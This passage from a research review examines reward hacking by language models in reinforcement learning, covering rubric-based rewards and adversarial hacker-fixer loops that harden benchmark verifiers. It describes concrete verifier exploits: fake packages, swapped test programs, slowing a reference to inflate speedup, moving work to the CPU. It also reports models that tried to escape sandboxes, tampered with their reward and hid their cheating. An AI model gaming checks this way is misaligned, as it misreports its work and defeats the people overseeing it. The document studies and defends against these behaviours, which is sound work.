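With human-written rubrics alone, the win rate rose by 16 points, but the gain disappeared after correcting for length. The policy had apparently learned to write longer answers. The new criteria added another 8 or 9 points, of which only 2 to 4 remained after the correction. They seem to have improved the answers somewhat without removing the advantage of length. On two tests with definite answers, where length can't raise scores in this way, the new criteria improved slightly on the human-written rubrics, from 36.2% to 38.1% in graduate-level science and from 79.9% to 80.5% in school mathematics.

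The length exploit may have persisted partly because the comparison was with the previous step. Like CUDA-L1's check for sudden jumps in reward, such a comparison can miss gradual change, such as answers that grow by a few words at a time. A comparison with the initial policy would show the accumulated change. The corrected win rate was slightly better with that comparison, although a difference of about one point could be chance.

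Comparing two answers worked better than looking at one. When o3-mini saw a single answer at a time, the win rate was 48.1%, and the score on the science test fell below that of the human-written rubrics. Seeing two answers together seems to make flaws easier to recognise.

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) applies a related method to a model that searches for sources and writes long reports with citations. At every step, GPT-4.1 reads all the current answers to a question, along with the search results, and writes positive criteria for their strengths and negative ones for their faults. GPT-4.1 can thus recognise and patch exploits without human involvement, such as copying passages word for word from the sources, which makes the citations look very precise.

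To keep the list short, the system drops any criterion that gives all the current answers the same score and keeps those with the widest spread of scores. This makes sense because training here, as in CUDA-L1, rewards answers relative to one another, so a penalty for copying from the sources has no effect if every answer copies. But the system then discards the patch both when every answer copies and when none do. If copying disappeared and later came back, GPT-4.1 would have to notice it again.

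During reinforcement learning, DR Tulu's average score on four research benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 65.6. Those benchmarks use rubrics that people wrote or checked, so they are fairly independent of GPT-4.1's criteria, but as rubrics they can still have the same omissions. Shao and colleagues don't report how much copying remained.

### What a rubric leaves out

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of exploits that survive in rubrics. The researchers trained policies on fixed rubrics for medical and science questions, then had the answers evaluated by three models that were not used in training: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

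These judges preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of questions when they had the medical rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when they didn't. On scales from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered conciseness by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85.

The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things. Criteria of this kind carried about 90% of the weight. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) quotes one such criterion, which requires an answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy. Only about 9% of the weight was on avoiding faults or getting facts right. Listing the facts a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that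 they found a correlation and have not shown that this imbalance causes the decline.

This is evidence against the strongest reading of the central claim. The judges that rewarded the worse answers could tell they were worse when assessing them as a whole without the rubric, so these models were able to detect the exploit. A rubric writer given those verdicts could probably have recognised it too, though the experiment did not include revising the rubric. All the judges were language models, so neither result would reveal flaws they share.

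Mahmoud and colleagues also measured how often policies fooled the judge used in training. Every 25 steps, they calculated what share of the criteria newly accepted by this judge were rejected by all three outside judges. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

The weaker training judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but both made the same kinds in nearly the same proportions, much as the research on correlated errors would predict. The most common mistake was accepting an answer that met only one part of a criterion with several parts. A rubric writer could prevent some of these mistakes by splitting such criteria into single requirements.

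The researchers found a way to detect, without an outside judge, when the policy trained with the weak judge had stopped improving. Training reward never showed this. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without it. As the policy improved, its behavior with and without the rubric became more similar. With the weak judge, this convergence stopped in the middle of training, within 100 steps of the point where the outside judges' scores peaked. A developer can use this measure to decide when to stop training, but not to identify which criterion is at fault.

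Several systems try to limit such exploits without waiting for a writer to recognise them. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses program checks wherever possible and shows the judge only the material it needs for each criterion. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out random criteria at every step, which makes it harder for a policy to specialise in satisfying a particular set. Neither can supply a criterion the rubric lacks. *RubricArmor* (2026) addresses this gap by repairing incomplete rubrics before the policy trains on them.

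## Hacker-fixer loops: searching for exploits before training

A hacker-fixer loop looks for exploits before any policy trains on the task, whereas most of the loops described so far can patch an exploit only after it turns up during training. One language model tries to cheat on the task, another patches the verifier whenever the cheating works, and the cycle repeats. Exploits are much easier to recognize in this setup because the first model is told to cheat, so any high score it gets is suspect.

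The strongest evidence against the central claim is that, in the best results, patches written by a weak model stopped much stronger attackers. But when the weak model had less information, the same loop classified a verifier as robust even though one strong model could still beat it as often as before.

### The audit behind the loop

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) began *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* by measuring how common exploitable verifiers are. They took 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks in which an AI agent works at the command line, for example to configure a server or repair a script. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 tried to pass the verifiers without doing the work. The models could not see the verifiers' code, but they succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%.

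One task asked for a virtual display that supports three screen resolutions. Agents passed it by installing empty packages with the right names, starting a dummy process with the right name, or replacing the program that reports the resolutions with one that prints the expected answer. A patch against any one of these exploits leaves the other two open, so one round of patching is often not enough.

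The researchers used a language-model judge to decide which passing attempts were hacks. They manually checked the first 49 tasks with a confirmed hack and found no false positives. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) describes a stricter method that confirms exploits by running them.

Papers differ on the number of hackable tasks, and all their counts are minimums. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) lists 331 hackable tasks from the same collection of 3,632 hacks. A follow-up, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), gives 409 of 1,860. The first loop paper counts 13 hackable tasks in Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used set of 89 tasks, and the follow-up counts 47. Both papers count 238 in SETA, a collection of automatically generated tasks, so they must differ in how they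 count the other four benchmarks.

### Three roles and two additions

Each round of the loop has three phases:

1. The hacker tries to pass the verifier without solving the task. It has up to three attempts per round, and later attempts include notes on why the earlier ones failed.
2. The fixer reads a record of the successful hack and edits a copy of the verifier to block it. If the fixer thinks the hacker solved the task honestly, it can leave the verifier alone.
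3. The solver attempts the task honestly against the patched verifier. If it passes, the loop keeps the patch. Otherwise the loop discards the patch, and the fixer tries again with a record of what went wrong.

Without the solver, the fixer could block every exploit by rejecting every submission. The loop stops after ten rounds of attack, or earlier if the hacker fails all three attempts in a round. It then labels the task "robust", which means only that this hacker found nothing more.

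Zhong and colleagues made two additions to help the loop find more exploits. The first lets the hacker read the verifier's code, but not change it. A policy in training usually can't read this code, so the hacker has an advantage over the policies it stands in for. On one task from KernelBench, the GPU kernel benchmark, a hacker with this access exploited the fact that speedup is the reference's running time divided by the kernel's. It slowed down the reference instead of speeding up its own kernel, and the verifier reported a speedup of 93,862. None of 49 attempts without access to the code used this exploit, although the formula alone could have suggested it.

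The second addition is a shared pool of patches. Tasks from one benchmark often use the same checking code, so a patch for one may protect the others. Fixers add generally useful patches to the pool, and fixers working on other tasks import them.

### Results on KernelBench

Gemini 3 Flash acted as both hacker and fixer. Zhong and colleagues then tested the patched verifier against two stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, neither of which could read the verifier's code. In one test, the attackers received descriptions of 15 publicly reported exploits. In the other, they were told to get a high score by any means but got no hints about how. An attack counted as successful if the kernel passed the correctness check with a reported speedup of at least 12x.

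| Verifier | Known exploits, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Unprompted, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Known exploits, Claude Opus 4.7 | Unprompted, Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 76% | 44% | 61% |
| After round 2 | 17% | 2% | 11% | 2% |
| After round 5 | 41% | 61% | 15% | 2% |
| After round 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Final | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The attack success rate stayed at 0% from round 8 to the end. (The sharp rise at round 5 has to do with patches that were too strict, which a later part of this section explains.)

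The test was easier than real training would be. The researchers collected the attackers' kernels once and scored the same kernels against each version of the verifier. They argue that reusing the kernels makes no difference, because the attackers never saw the verifier or their results. But a policy in training receives a reward after every attempt, so it can learn from failures and adapt to a patch.

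The zeros also don't rule out successful exploits. Each model made 49 unprompted attacks, and zero successes in 49 independent attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%. Zhong and colleagues set the threshold for success at a speedup of 12, so a kernel that faked a speedup of 5 would not have counted. They chose 12 to exclude some kernels that gained speed from less precise arithmetic, which they considered arguably legitimate.

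### Why a weaker model's patches held

Zhong and colleagues call this weak-to-strong hardening, meaning that a weaker model's patches resist a stronger attacker. They attribute this to the patches closing underlying weaknesses in the verifier, regardless of how an attacker would have discovered them.

The final verifier supports this explanation. It runs the reference and the submitted kernel in separate processes, which makes it much harder for the kernel to interfere with the reference. It saves the original versions of important functions before loading the submission, so replacing them later has no effect. It chooses its random inputs unpredictably, so a kernel can't prepare the answers in advance. Each measure blocks a family of exploits, including variants the hacker never tried. The patches to the simulated regulations in the previous section were often much narrower because they targeted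 an exploit's wording.

Sharing patches also mattered. Fixers working on 45 of the 100 tasks contributed to the pool. The researchers tested the first task's verifier, which kept 15 of these contributions, all from 13 other tasks. The attackers therefore faced the combined results of many separate searches.

This success may not carry over to benchmarks with more varied verifiers. All the KernelBench tasks in the experiment use the same checking code, so one good patch protects them all.

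### A loop that stopped too early

The researchers also ran the loop without one or both additions. The table shows how well the resulting verifiers resisted attack.

| Hacker reads the verifier | Shared patches | Declared robust after | Unprompted, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Unprompted, Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Round 2 | 20% | 61% |
| No | Yes | Round 5 | 0% | 6% |
| Yes | No | Round 8 | 0% | 0% |
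| Yes | Yes | Never | 0% | 0% |

The first row is the best evidence in these experiments for the central claim. With neither addition, the hacker ran out of exploits after two rounds, and the loop classified the task as robust. Claude Opus 4.7 still succeeded in 61% of unprompted attacks and 44% of attacks with known exploits, the same rates as against the original verifier. Since the researchers scored the same kernels both times, two rounds of patching apparently stopped none of Claude's successful exploits.

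In the other rows, Gemini 3 Flash closed nearly all of these exploits when it shared patches across tasks, even without reading the verifier, so they were not a true blind spot for the model. Either some of the hackers found Claude's exploits, or the patches were broad enough to stop exploits that nobody had found.

Sharing could make this much difference just by adding attempts. Suppose a hacker finds a particular exploit in 2% of attempts. With three attempts, the hacker will miss it 94% of the time, and the loop may then mark the task as robust. With three attempts on each of 100 tasks, the hacker will miss it only 0.2% of the time, since 0.98³⁰⁰ is about 0.002.

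The central claim correctly describes the first loop at the point where it stopped, because the remaining exploits were ones its hacker had not found. But the hacker missed them mostly because it had too little information and too few attempts, and better procedures can provide more of both without a better model.

### Whether a hacker of the same generation is enough

Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the loop can defend only against exploits its hacker finds, but they consider it well suited to cases where the hacker and the policy are the same class of model. They reason that models from the same generation have similar training data and abilities, so the hacker should be unlikely to miss an exploit that the policy would find.

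Results from the loop with neither addition only partly support this view. Gemini 3 Flash's patches cut the success rate of unprompted attacks by its relative Gemini 3.1 Pro from 76% to 20%, but made no difference to Claude's. Being from the same model family seems to have mattered more than having a similar release date, which fits the earlier finding that models from one company tend to make similar mistakes.

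This is one comparison on one verifier, and Claude Opus 4.7 may have done better because it is a stronger model. Still, a developer protecting a benchmark for several companies' models can't rely on one hacker just because it is recent.

The argument is more convincing when the hacker starts as a copy of the policy, but training then changes the policy. A prompted hacker gets a few attempts at each version of a verifier, while a policy may get thousands, each followed by a reward. An exploit that the original model would almost never try can become common after it succeeds a few times.

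### Terminal Bench

The loop was less successful on Terminal Bench, where the tasks and their tests vary much more. Gemini 3 Flash played all three roles on 77 tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro then attacked the patched versions.

| Type of attempt | Original verifiers | Patched verifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Known exploits | 50% | 39% |
| Unprompted attacks | 39% | 17% |
| Honest solutions accepted | 76% | 65% |

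The known exploits came from human researchers, and most worked by tampering with the programs or the environment that the tests rely on. The most successful one left a program running in the background that waited for the tests to appear and then replaced them. The patches reduced its success rate only from 87% to 73%. Zhong and colleagues write that some of the human discoveries in their tests needed creative leaps that agents currently miss. Bercovich and colleagues add that the exploits in their collection are harder to patch because they are specific to individual tasks.

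The drop in accepted honest solutions partly offsets these gains. Honest attempts passed 37 percentage points more often than unprompted attacks before the patches and about 48 points more often afterwards, so if every pass earns the same reward, honest work became relatively more rewarding. But the lead of honest attempts over known exploits stayed at about 26 points, because both pass rates fell by the same amount. The patches would therefore have given a policy that had already learned one of these exploits no extra incentive to abandon it.

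On this benchmark, sharing patches without letting the hacker read the verifier seems to have made known exploits more successful. Excluding attempts that a judge considered honest, the success rate rose from 43% to 51%. The researchers think the hacker never found this kind of exploit, and the shared patches added code that the exploits could use.

### Patches that reject honest work

Some patches on Terminal Bench rejected correct solutions because they required one approach. In one task, the agent had to repair a program that fits a statistical model. Hackers falsely reported that the program had finished successfully, so the fixer added a test that compared the program's intermediate calculations with a reference. The test blocked the false reports but also rejected honest solutions that changed the formula in a reasonable way.

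The problem was much worse on KernelBench, where the unedited final verifier accepted no honest kernels from either test model. To save time, the researchers had used a fixed reference solution as the solver instead of a language model. The task instructions recommended PyTorch's standard method for loading custom GPU code, but the reference never used it. The reference therefore still passed when patches blocked that method, and the loop kept those patches.

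In round 11, the fixer happened to test the standard method, found the problem and corrected it. That version accepted 94% of Gemini's honest kernels but only 22% of Claude's. In the next rounds, the loop imported the faulty patch from the shared pool again and undid the correction, which shows that sharing can spread bad patches as well as good ones.

After the run, Zhong and colleagues showed the fixer an honest kernel that the verifier had rejected and asked for the smallest change that would let it pass. The fixer relaxed two checks, and the final verifier accepted 98% of Gemini's honest kernels and 92% of Claude's while still blocking every test attack. The KernelBench results reported earlier come from verifiers with these checks relaxed, so they depend on one additional repair made after the loop ended.

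This also explains the jump at round 5. Before the checks were relaxed, the round 5 verifier stopped all of Gemini's unprompted attacks, but it also rejected every honest kernel. Afterward, 61% of the attacks succeeded. The over-strict checks had hidden weaknesses that other patches closed only by round 8. An attack success rate of 0% is therefore meaningful only if the verifier also accepts honest work.

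### Tasks that no verifier can check

Some tasks leave no evidence to distinguish an honest solution from a shortcut. One Terminal Bench task asks the agent to destroy a file by overwriting it several times. Inside the task's container, an isolated environment without access to the underlying disk, a file destroyed this way looks the same as one that was only deleted. Even a fixer that fully understood the shortcut couldn't write a test for it, so someone would have to redesign the task.

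The design of a whole benchmark can cause a similar problem. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a system called BenchJack to attack and patch ten benchmarks, with the coding agent Claude Code doing both. A single round of patches stopped almost all the original exploits. But when BenchJack attacked again, it found new ones, and hackability had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. In the others, risky design choices, such as running the agent and the evaluator in the same process, made the patches easy to get around.

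Three rounds of patching reduced the share of hackable tasks on the four better-designed benchmarks from nearly 100% to under 10%, and to 0% on two of them. This is weaker evidence than the KernelBench result because BenchJack was also the final attacker. A 0% means only that BenchJack found no more exploits, just as "robust" meant only that no more had been found when Claude's exploits still worked.

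### Isolating the verifier first

Before starting the loop, Zeng and colleagues changed the setup so that it copies only the files the agent was supposed to produce into a fresh environment and runs the tests there. An agent therefore gains nothing by tampering with programs on its own machine unless the tampered files are among those copied. The fixer can change both the tests and the list of files to copy.

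The system also does more to protect honest solutions. A reviewer checks that a patch doesn't change what counts as completing the task, and the system tests the patch on saved honest solutions. A solver that sees neither the verifier nor a reference solution then attempts the task. In one case, all 11 saved solutions passed, but this solver's program failed because the patch had removed a file the program needed. The fixer restored the file and kept the defence against the exploit.

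GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, ran the loop on 102 Terminal Bench tasks that it could both solve and hack. The table shows how Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, did against the patched tasks. The last column reports a harder test in which the attacker can read the verifier.

| Verifier | Honest solutions accepted | Unprompted attacks | Known exploits | Attacker reads the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
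| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Isolated, no patches | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| After 2 rounds | 92.8% | 18.3% | 10.5% | 76.8% |
| After 5 rounds | 91.8% | 13.1% | 7.2% | 72.9% |
| After 15 rounds | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

Isolation alone stopped most known exploits. After 15 rounds, the verifiers accepted nearly as many honest solutions as before. The loop costs an estimated $1.45 per task for Terminal Bench, and the benchmark's official repository has adopted an earlier version of the loop to audit tasks.

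When the hacker in the loop couldn't read the verifier, progress almost stopped after two rounds. Claude's unprompted attacks succeeded 26.8% of the time after round two and 25.8% after round fifteen. Repeating the search with the same limited information added very little, as the central claim predicts.

The last column of the table shows that many exploits remained even when the hacker could read the code. Another small model, GPT-5.6 Terra, ran the loop on KernelBench. Attackers there almost never succeeded when they couldn't read the verifier, but succeeded in 44% to 81% of attempts, depending on the model, when they could. A policy in training wouldn't normally be able to read the verifier, but it might discover some of the same exploits by trial and error.

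In one KernelBench task, the hacker kept finding new exploits after the fixer had blocked earlier ones. The hacker first tampered with the saved reference answers, then read them, then altered the reference program, and the fixer blocked each method. Next, the hacker calculated correct results for the correctness check but returned zeros while the verifier timed the kernel, so the fixer checked every timed result. The hacker then stored one correct result and returned it repeatedly, which worked because the inputs never changed. The fixer then supplied new inputs for every run.

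After that fifth patch, the hacker failed three times and the loop marked the task as robust. Claude Opus 5 then found another exploit. It moved the work to the CPU, where the timer did not measure it. The earlier patches were sensible, but none dealt with work done outside the GPU.

These results also test more directly the view that a hacker of the same generation is enough. GPT-5.6 Sol is from the same family and generation as Luna, but it is the stronger model. When Sol could read the patched Terminal Bench verifiers, as Luna had during the loop, it still succeeded in 49% of attacks. Being of the same generation therefore did not make up for the difference in ability.

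### From patched verifiers to trained policies

Neither Zhong and colleagues nor Zeng and colleagues trained a policy on their patched verifiers. The best available evidence from real training comes from *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on two Xiaomi models. Before training, an agent repeatedly searched the training tasks for exploits, and the developers used its findings to improve the tasks. During the final run, hacking that their audits could detect stayed below 2% of attempts for both models. This is encouraging, but the developers had no comparison run without the search, and the figure excludes hacks the audits missed.

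Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives a reason to repair tasks before a policy can learn from them. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments with known exploits or a history of reward hacking. In simulated tests, the model then tried to break out of its restricted environment, attack other systems and tamper with its own reward. Before this training, the model did not misbehave to the same degree.

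In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems that included reward hacking and broken tasks. It put the flagged environments back into use only after repairs. It also found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings, so an exploit can go unrepaired even after a search finds it.

Exploitable tests may not always do this much damage. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* cites a training experiment on short Python problems in which leaky tests changed the score on held-out problems by only 0.20 points. That experiment measured coding performance, though, and a policy can learn to cheat without losing its coding ability.

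### Asking the policy to announce its exploits

A simpler method uses the policy itself as the hacker. Before the real training run, developers do a trial run in which they prompt the policy to look for unintended exploits, use any it finds, and write a fixed marker with an explanation each time. Exploits still earn reward in this run, but the developers can find them by searching the policy's answers for the marker. They check which exploits are real and repair the task. They repeat this until no new exploits appear, then train a fresh policy with the normal prompt.

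Unlike a hacker that only follows a prompt, the trial run trains the model, which strengthens whatever earns reward and may uncover exploits that the original model would rarely try. Developers can encourage useful reports by adding a small reward for each real exploit and a small penalty for each false alarm. The method also reduces the policy's incentive to hide its cheating, because the prompt allows it. This matters because, in the AISI tests described earlier, models often failed to admit cheating when asked about it afterwards.

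The evidence so far is little more than an informal success in one environment. The method should work best when cheating takes deliberate planning, such as altering a test file. It is less likely to reveal habits that the policy follows without reasoning about them. For example, if a model already tends to flatter users and the reward favours flattery, training can strengthen the habit without the policy labelling it an exploit.
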